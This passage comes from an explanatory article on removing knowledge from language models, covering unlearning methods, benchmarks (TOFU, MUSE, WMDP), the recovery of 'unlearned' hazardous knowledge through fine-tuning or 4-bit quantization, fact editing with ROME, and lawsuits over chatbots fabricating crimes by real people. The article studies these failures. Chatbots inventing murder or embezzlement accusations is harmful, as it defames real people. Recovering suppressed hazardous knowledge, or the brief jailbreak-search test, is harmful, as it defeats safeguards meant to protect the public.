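Nobody can measure these probabilities directly for a large language model, because that would mean retraining it many times. A 2023 competition for image classifiers suggested training and unlearning more than 500 copies. Language model researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as test scores and attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data. The definition also assumes that someone can list the forget set. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a skill such as synthesising toxic molecules has no single correct forget set, so tests on dangerous knowledge measure something other than unlearning as defined here.

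### How the approximate methods work

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, instead raises the loss on the forget set. The software repeatedly calculates and applies small changes to the weights that should raise the loss on passages in that set, in the hope of roughly undoing the original training.

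Used alone, gradient ascent soon wrecks the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute this to the loss having no upper limit. The probability of a passage can always move closer to zero, so the method keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped producing the passage. The weights drift further from their starting values until the model writes gibberish.

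Most methods therefore add a second goal. At each step the software raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on examples from the retain set:

total loss = − loss on forget set + loss on retain set

Training then minimises the total. In a common variant, the second term penalises differences between the model's probabilities and the original model's on retained text. Either way, the developer's choice of how much weight to give each goal largely determines whether the method removes too little of the targeted knowledge or does too much damage to the rest of the model's abilities.

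Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed the first term instead. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats each forgotten passage as a worse answer that has no better partner. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to the passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

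(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer sets. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As r falls towards zero, so does the push, and the model is largely left alone once it has stopped producing the passage. The researchers proved, in a simplified setting, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent. A cruder relative of this method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

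Other methods target the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations for hazardous text and holds them steady for harmless text, so later layers receive a scrambled version of the hazardous text.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an early form of the method, which they then called CUT:

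1. Give the model a prompt that calls it an expert in, say, bioterrorism, and another that calls it a novice. The difference between the two sets of activations supplies a direction that stands for not knowing the subject.
2. Train the model so that its activations on hazardous documents shift in that direction.
3. At the same time, penalise any change in its activations on ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles.

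The training changes only three layers, which kept the computation manageable on a model with 34 billion weights. It also needs only a sample of documents on the subject, not a list of every fact to forget. That is a big advantage for dangerous knowledge, because nobody has such a list.

### Forgetting 200 invented authors

To test unlearning properly, researchers need to know exactly where a model learned something. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned two small models on this material, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the researchers could see what successful forgetting looked like by fine-tuning a comparison model on only the remaining authors.

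One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The test rewords this answer and compares the probability the model gives it with the probability it gives wrong answers, such as romance. This detects a model that no longer produces the right answer but still gives it a higher probability than the wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the results for all the authors the model was meant to forget with those of the comparison model. A p-value below 0.05 means that the two models are clearly different and the unlearning has failed.

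The team tried four methods, including gradient ascent and the "I don't know" training. None reached 0.05, even when the models had to forget only two authors. With 10 or 20 authors, some models reached it but had become useless for other purposes. Some produced gibberish after two rounds of unlearning, such as an answer about an author's career plans that ended in "running running running".

NPO improved on this considerably. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that it gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the 200 authors, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth. But the test does not examine the weights, so a pass means only that the test detected no difference between the two models' answers.

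### Eight methods on news articles

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real texts against six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner would want. The model should not reproduce the text or answer questions about its content, and nobody should be able to tell that the text was in the training data. The other three matter to the developer. The model should keep its other knowledge, and unlearning should still work when removal requests are large or come one after another.

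The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then applied eight unlearning methods. The table gives the news results for the first four criteria. The first three columns of numbers measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100. In the last column, a strongly negative number means the model still predicts the text of the unlearned articles unusually well, and a strongly positive number means it predicts that text badly enough to suggest the articles were removed.

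| Model | Copying forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles | Trace of training (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original model | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
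| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO, staying close to the original model | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |

The last two methods both begin by overtraining a copy of the model on the forget set. The task vector method measures how this changed the weights and subtracts that change from the original model. Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of the words that the overtrained copy prefers whenever the model answers, without changing the original model's weights. Who's Harry Potter does not count as unlearning under Marino and colleagues' definition.

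The goal is to match the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten articles but still scores 33.1 on questions about them, presumably because it can guess part of some answers. A score of 0 is therefore not perfect forgetting. Gradient ascent and NPO scored 0 because they broke the model, which could no longer answer questions about the retained articles either. The task vector had almost no effect. The methods that kept most of the retained knowledge left the model knowing much more about the forgotten articles than the retrained model did. No method came close to the retrained model in all four columns, either on these articles or on Harry Potter.

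The last column matters most for privacy. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model unlearns a patient's record so aggressively that it assigns the record a far lower probability than records it never trained on. Someone with a copy of the record can then work out that it was in the training data, and so that the patient probably had the disease. Marino and colleagues mention that researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Only plain gradient ascent scored near zero in that column on the news articles, and it ruined the model.

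### Hazardous knowledge before and after

The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark tests whether a model knows things that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, or attack computer systems. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Li and colleagues first reported 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Experts wrote the questions about subjects closely related to the most dangerous ones, to avoid publishing instructions for attackers.

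Li and colleagues applied the early form of RMU to two open-weight models and also measured their general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam that researchers often use:

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

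Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by at most four points. The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did much worse. One of them left the biology score at 59.5% and cut the general knowledge score to 45.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the method had only hidden the information. Simple classifiers predicted the answers from the unlearned model's activations only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. They concluded that the method did more than hide the information superficially. But they ran the prompt search on just two questions, and later tests led to a different conclusion.

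### What else the model loses

The drop in general knowledge was small overall but larger in subjects close to the knowledge being removed. Zephyr-7B lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, though it kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science. A nurse or a network administrator would notice the loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning in such fields may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

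Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern with their invented authors. In one experiment, as a model forgot the targeted authors, its knowledge of the other invented authors fell sharply, its knowledge of real authors fell less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) offers an explanation for methods like RMU, which disturb a layer's activations without regard to what each part represents. Harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations, so an indiscriminate disturbance affects both. The paper proposes a more selective disturbance.

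A single average score can mislead regulators about how much a correction has damaged a model's other knowledge. They should ask for scores in subjects close to the one removed, where the damage is likely to be.

Unlearning does more damage to a model when there is more data to remove or when requests are handled one after another. In the MUSE tests, the models lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. That knowledge also fell significantly when the researchers split the larger set into four requests and processed them in sequence. Under the GDPR, a developer can't save up requests for long. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for erasure 31 days apart, so the developer has to unlearn the first person's data before receiving the second request. A company with 50,000 requests could combine many of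 them, but each batch would then be larger.

Unlearning can also affect people who never requested it. Marino and colleagues point to an "onion effect", in which removing some people's data makes it easier to expose the data of others who remain in the training set.

### Hidden knowledge comes back

The tests so far mostly measure what a model will say. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, examined what information remains in the weights. They count a fact as removed only if no one could work it out from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but after unlearning, the weights should look no different than if it had been founded in 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero.

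To test whether unlearning removes knowledge, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining facts, it must have kept them despite the unlearning if it did well on the test.

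The tests covered three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers) and three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, including questions from WMDP. They included only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. In every case, the unlearned model recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same extra training.

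The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery to 88% of that would be about 53%, or roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. By either measure, most of the information was still in the weights. The forgotten dates came back even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, the level of guessing.

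To check that their test could detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and their test quickly brought it back to 83%. But the test might miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a separate part of the model, so passing the test does not prove that the facts are gone. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which nobody can split into independent facts.

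More encouragingly, facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, again random birthdays, came back far less. RMU still failed, but with the other two methods the unlearned model recovered less than 35% of the original's accuracy. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31% right after the same training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset.

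This helps a company that fine-tuned a model on a customer's records and wants to undo it. But it also means that the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks may overstate how robust unlearning is for information learned in pretraining, such as a phone number, because both test on material that researchers added by fine-tuning.

Unlearned knowledge can return even without further training. Companies routinely compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this compression can accidentally undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other knowledge, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After compression to 4 bits per weight, they retained 83%. One model that had unlearned the Harry Potter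 books went from 13% to about 89%.

Compression to 4 bits can undo unlearning because rounding erases small changes to the weights. Unlearning methods keep their changes very small to avoid harming the rest of the model. Their typical learning rates, which control the size of each update, are at most a thirtieth of the rate originally used to train Llama 3 8B. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, in a group whose largest weight is 1. Compression to 4 bits rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of 0.125, so both values become 0.25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the rounding intervals are sixteen times finer and the two values remain different, which fits the finding that 8-bit compression had little effect.

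Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive compression by making larger changes to only the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten text. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings and the models were unstable. The problem is hard to avoid because changes large enough to survive compression risk damaging the rest of the model. Developers can at least test the compressed version they intend to release, and regulators who see good results should ask which version was tested.

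### Where unlearning stands in 2026

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after training on harmless data, after training on the retain set alone, and, in research from this year, after a single step of fine-tuning. The recovery after retain-set training is especially worrying because such training resembles an ordinary update. A model could pass its tests on the day it is corrected and fail them after the next release, even if nobody attacks it.

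*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts unlearning methods by how deep their effect goes. It places most gradient-based methods, which make up much of the field's work, at the shallowest level, suppression. Methods at the next level weaken the information inside the model without fully removing it, and an attacker may recover part of it.

Researchers are now trying to remove knowledge from deeper levels of the model than its output, and to measure whether they have succeeded. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* checks for changes inside the model as well as in its answers, and tests closely related knowledge separately from general knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that a model can stop giving sensitive answers while its internal activations still reveal the information, and proposes a method for erasing it from the activations. Activations may be a better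 target than the output, but the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on them in 2024 found almost no trace of knowledge that was still in the weights.

DareU, a method from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), resists relearning better than older methods. When the researchers trained unlearned models on the forgotten material again, the DareU model recovered it more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training. It still fell short of a model retrained from scratch without the material. The experiment used TOFU's invented authors, so it doesn't show whether DareU would resist as well when the knowledge comes from pretraining.

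*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) covers repeated requests to remove facts that a model has already learned. Its method, JensUn++, makes a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget four subjects in turn: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. This is closer to what developers face than a single request about invented people. One of the paper's measures is how low a probability the model assigns to the right answers afterwards. This is useful for judging ordinary use, but it can't distinguish a forgotten fact from a hidden one.

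These methods narrow the gap between unlearning and retraining, but the evidence for them comes from small models and is not a guarantee. Distilling the unlearned model into a new one may leave less of the unwanted knowledge behind, but that is itself a form of retraining. For dangerous knowledge, leaving the material out of pretraining is still the more robust option, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed.

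How much the hidden knowledge matters depends on who can access the weights. People using a chatbot on a company's servers normally can't retrain or compress it, so unlearning can work like a filter built into the model. That may be enough for the woman with the phone number if the company retests the model after every update. Li and colleagues developed their method with this setting in mind. They suggest that if a company lets customers fine-tune its model, it should unlearn the hazardous material after the fine-tuning and before deploying the model.

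None of this helps once the weights are public. Some people will set out to undo the unlearning, and many others may undo it unintentionally when they compress the model to run it on their own computers. A developer who relies on unlearning to make an open-weight model safe is therefore relying on thousands of people not to compress it.

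## Can a false statement about a person be edited out?

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the story was set.

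In March 2025 the advocacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relied on the GDPR's general principle that personal data must be accurate, not on the right to correction in Article 16. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine, but it did not ask for a new model.

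By then ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person. Holmen had complained to OpenAI directly and received a template reply, so the update was probably not a response to his case. noyb argued that he still couldn't be certain the story was gone unless OpenAI retrained the entire model.

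OpenAI has its European office in Dublin, and by the end of June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken over as lead authority. noyb had tried to avoid this, arguing that the Dublin office mostly handled sales and that OpenAI made the decisions about the model in the United States. Twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

An earlier complaint has taken even longer. In April 2024, noyb filed it for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date on prompts containing the person's name only by blocking everything else about the person too. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement and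 then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the DPC passed the complaint to its complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending nearly two and a half years after it was filed.

### Why there is nothing to delete

noyb's point about retraining would be a good one if ChatGPT had memorised a false article about Holmen. As far as anyone knows, no such article exists, and a model trained without any page that mentions him could still invent an answer.

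A model may invent a different answer each time it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Correcting the first date would not have fixed the other two.

The paper explains this with a statistical argument. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can't work out the date from general patterns. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so developers have a reason to build models that guess.

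Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found part of the mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Some features make the model decline to answer by default, and others, active for familiar names, switch off that refusal. When the researchers activated the features that switch off refusal for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not know, it answered that he plays chess. A name that is only slightly familiar might cause the same error without interference. This suggests that the model's readiness to answer is a better target for correction than the particular story about Holmen.

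Sometimes a fabrication has a recognisable origin in true documents. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a journalist who had reported on court cases for years and whom a chatbot described as the culprit in those cases. The developer could remove his articles from the training data, but the articles are accurate, and other people need the information in them.

Finding the documents about a particular person is hard. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes OpenAI's response to a Dutch complainant who asked what data it had used. OpenAI said that its training data has no index by person, and that it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but would not find everything about the complainant that way. It ran such a search and found no match. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future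 training runs. That promise is useful to someone worried about memorisation, but it would do little for Holmen, because a model trained on less information about him would have to guess more.

Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about a real person can legally be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that test, the statement about Holmen should qualify, because the answer he received reads like a news summary.

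### Rewriting one fact in the weights

A fabrication has no forget set, so developers can't use unlearning to remove it, but they can try model editing, which doesn't need one. The developer specifies a prompt and the answer the model should give, and a program calculates a small change to the weights that makes the model give that answer. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

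The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. They scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored its internal activations one location at a time. Restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name did the most to bring back the answer "Seattle".

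Each layer contains a component that processes every token separately, and ROME treats the second matrix of weights in that component as a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject, the key, goes in. Another list representing what the model associates with the subject, the value, comes out. An edit then takes three steps:

1. Put the person's name after a few dozen short, random pieces of text, record what enters the matrix at the last token of the name, and average the results. This gives the key, k\*.
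2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the new fact when it comes out of the matrix, while changing the model's general idea of the person as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*.

If W is the original matrix, the new one is

W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia. The term in brackets is the gap between the value the model should retrieve and the value it retrieves now. The list u determines which other keys the change affects, and C reduces u's weight in the directions that ordinary text uses most. Because u multiplied by k\* is exactly 1, the edited matrix turns k\* into v\*. The change has rank one, meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of uᵀ.

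Suppose a model describes Odalys Brennick, an invented piano tuner, as a convicted fraudster. In GPT-2 XL the key has 6,400 numbers and the value has 1,600, but two of each are enough to show the calculation. Let k\* be (2, 1) and let W return every key unchanged, so that the value for "fraudster" is also (2, 1). The search finds that (2, 4) makes the model answer "piano tuner", so the gap is (0, 3). Suppose ordinary text uses the first number more heavily than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 2, and u is (0.25, 0.5). The first row of W stays at (1, 0), and the second changes from (0, 1) to (0.75, 2.5).

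| Whose name is in the prompt | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odalys Brennick | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| A person with a very similar key | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) | (2, 3.5) |
| A person with a different key | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The edit works for Brennick and does not affect the third person. But it moves the second person's value by 2.7, nine tenths of the change intended for Brennick, so the model may now describe that person as a piano tuner too. Someone who shares Brennick's name is the most likely to be affected this way, because the key comes from the name.

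Such an edit overrides an answer without removing its cause. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Developers can therefore change an answer without finding its source.

Editing also requires a new statement to replace the false one. The wrong date of birth can be replaced with the right one, although the man concerned may not want ChatGPT to give that out either. Editing fits Holmen's case badly because he isn't a public figure, so the model should answer his question by saying it has no information about him. A developer could edit in that answer, but the model might then give it even when a user has just pasted in a page about him.

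### Where edits fail

People rarely ask a chatbot only the question that the developer corrected. If a model is corrected to say that Brennick is a piano tuner, it should also stop answering questions about her trial. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions that combine several facts, such as the nationality of the spouse of a country's leader. Before any edits, the model GPT-J answered 43% of them correctly. After the editing method ROME changed facts that the questions depended on, the model could state about 90% of the new facts but answered only about 8% of the combined questions in line with them.

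*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gaps. The method that did best in its tests puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, this is also much easier to do.

Tests that ask direct questions have also made editing look better than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions from standard datasets, then let the models answer freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with around 96% in earlier research.

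Most of that gap came from how earlier researchers had tested. They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks only whether it predicts the next token. If the model gets the first word wrong, the test supplies the right one and continues, so an early error can't affect the rest. Many tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. A model that answered "a piano tuner, who was convicted of fraud" would pass, because the test would discard everything after "tuner", including the words that matter to a person complaining of defamation.

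*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to Holmen's problem because it tests edits on more than 6,000 false answers that models had actually given. Older benchmarks often did not check that the model was wrong before the edit. Methods with near-perfect scores on those benchmarks did much worse on the new test, and the researchers warned that the old scores may be a poor guide to how well a method corrects real errors.

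Repeated edits cause further damage because each one disturbs the weights a little, and the disturbances add up. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, the methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in sequence. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people could easily receive 1,000 valid complaints. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), by some of the same researchers, found that even one ROME edit can occasionally make a model collapse.

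AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this damage. It collects the keys of knowledge that should stay the same into a matrix, K₀, and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. It then projects every proposed change, Δ, onto these directions with a matrix P, chosen so that P K₀ is approximately zero. It follows that

(W + ΔP) K₀ ≈ W K₀

and the protected keys produce nearly the same values as before. The projection takes a single extra line of code, and it improved the performance of existing methods of the ROME type by more than a third on average. It protects only the knowledge that K₀ represents, however, and a private person with Brennick's surname is unlikely to be in a sample of Wikipedia.

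Newer methods handle far more edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports up to a million on one model. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either. At the rate *FisherEdit* achieved, the edits for 50,000 complaints would take about 28 hours, plus preparation. This estimate assumes that the last batch would work as well as the first.

Edits also have to survive the developer's next update. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits decay when a developer trains the edited model further, and that AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than those of MEMIT, an older method that succeeded ROME. AlphaEdit makes small, carefully placed changes to protect other knowledge, and later training may overwrite these more easily. A developer could reapply its edits after every update, but it would have to keep a list of the people concerned and test each correction again.

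Editing can therefore help with a stable error that has a definite right answer. It is poorly suited to most fabrications about people, because the next user may ask a different question and get a different fabrication.

### Blocking the name

Developers can also stop the chatbot from writing about the person at all. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It stopped with an error message, even mid-sentence. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

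By then users had found other names with the same effect. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Edwards, 2024, Ars Technica) linked several of them to earlier complaints. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation. Another was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal but whom ChatGPT described as having gone to prison for it. In 2023 Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this, and he never sued, according to a Yam News (2026) review of five such disputes.

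A block of this kind is crude, but it works for every question that leads to the name, whatever story the model would have made up. Editing often fails to do this. The block also keeps working after the developer updates the weights, as long as the filter stays in place.

Blocking a name also causes problems for other people. Many men are called David Mayer, and while the block lasted none of them could use ChatGPT to improve a CV with their name on it. Edwards gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a pupil of that name. Anyone could also misuse the block. A tester hid the name in an image in barely legible type, and it stopped ChatGPT when a user uploaded the picture. A website owner could do much the same to keep ChatGPT from processing a page.

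Blocking a name can also harm the person who complained. Blocking Hood's name hides the false story about prison, but it also hides the fact that he reported the bribery. This hardly matters for a private person like Holmen, who has no public record to lose, but a politician or journalist may depend on people being able to look them up. The David Mayer episode also confirmed CNIL's warning about blacklists, since users worked out who was on OpenAI's list by trying names.

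A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a criminal accusation for which the chatbot has found no reliable source. Web search seems to have solved Holmen's problem in roughly this way, but it does not guarantee accuracy. James Keene, whose time as an undercover informant in a prison became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that one of them described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If he is right, the system misreported an accurate source, perhaps because it confused Keene with another man in the story. Neither retraining without a false document nor editing a stored fact would obviously have prevented that error.

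### What defamation courts have asked for

Defamation law could put more pressure on developers than data protection authorities have so far, but it may not have helped Holmen. JD Harriman, a lawyer interviewed in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025), pointed out that a defamatory statement must reach someone other than the person it describes, and the chatbot gave its answer only to Holmen. He also doubted that people should take a chatbot's statements as fact.

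The first major American ruling favoured the developer, partly for that second reason. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled the group's money. The lawsuit contained no such claim, and Walters was not a party to it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

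According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the court gave three independent reasons for its ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damage. The court therefore had no reason to consider whether OpenAI should correct its model. On the first reason, Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that Riehl knew that chatbots make things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Yam News found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

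The ruling offers less protection than it appears to, because the facts were so favourable to OpenAI. Riehl knew more about chatbots than most readers do, and he was able to check the accusation against the original document within an hour and a half, which few readers could do.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim on both points. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River put its losses in 2024 at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it too late. By mid-November, Yam News had found no ruling on whether the summary was defamatory.

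Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two developers. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta had already tried to fix the problem, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly apologised that the fix had not addressed the underlying cause. They settled in August for an undisclosed sum. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI, so the only public promise about correction concerned Meta's models in general, not statements about Starbuck.

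In October 2025 he sued Google. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), lists 22 statements that Google's models produced between August and October of that year. They include accusations of rape, stalking and a shooting in a Nashville car park, with invented victims and links to articles that do not exist. The accusers' names changed from one answer to the next. If the list is accurate, editing individual statements would not have helped him, because a model corrected about the shooting could still have invented a stalking charge.

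Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. The Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused in July 2026 in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* because she knew of no binding precedent that required him to explain this at such an early stage. As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. He alleges that his lawyers had warned Google in writing twice before any of the 22 statements appeared, and Adams held that failing to act on such warnings could help prove his case.

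That distinguishes the case from Walters's, in which nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer would probably be false. If other courts agree, a developer that receives a credible complaint will have to act on it or risk paying damages. This would be close to a duty to correct, but without any rule about the method. Keene's case is similar, since he alleges that the false summaries continued until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his claim proceed that month.

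But Adams was only deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. For now, she accepted Google's own chatbot as a source for the claim that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly accuse the chatbot of routinely producing falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. The number may well be fabricated too.

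In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading, through Grok, the false claim that the campaign group Campact lives on taxpayers' money. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that another German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews and that Google is contesting the decision. An injunction like Hamburg's forbids a statement but leaves the developer to work out how to prevent it. No court appears to have ordered a developer to edit or retrain a model because of a false statement about a person.

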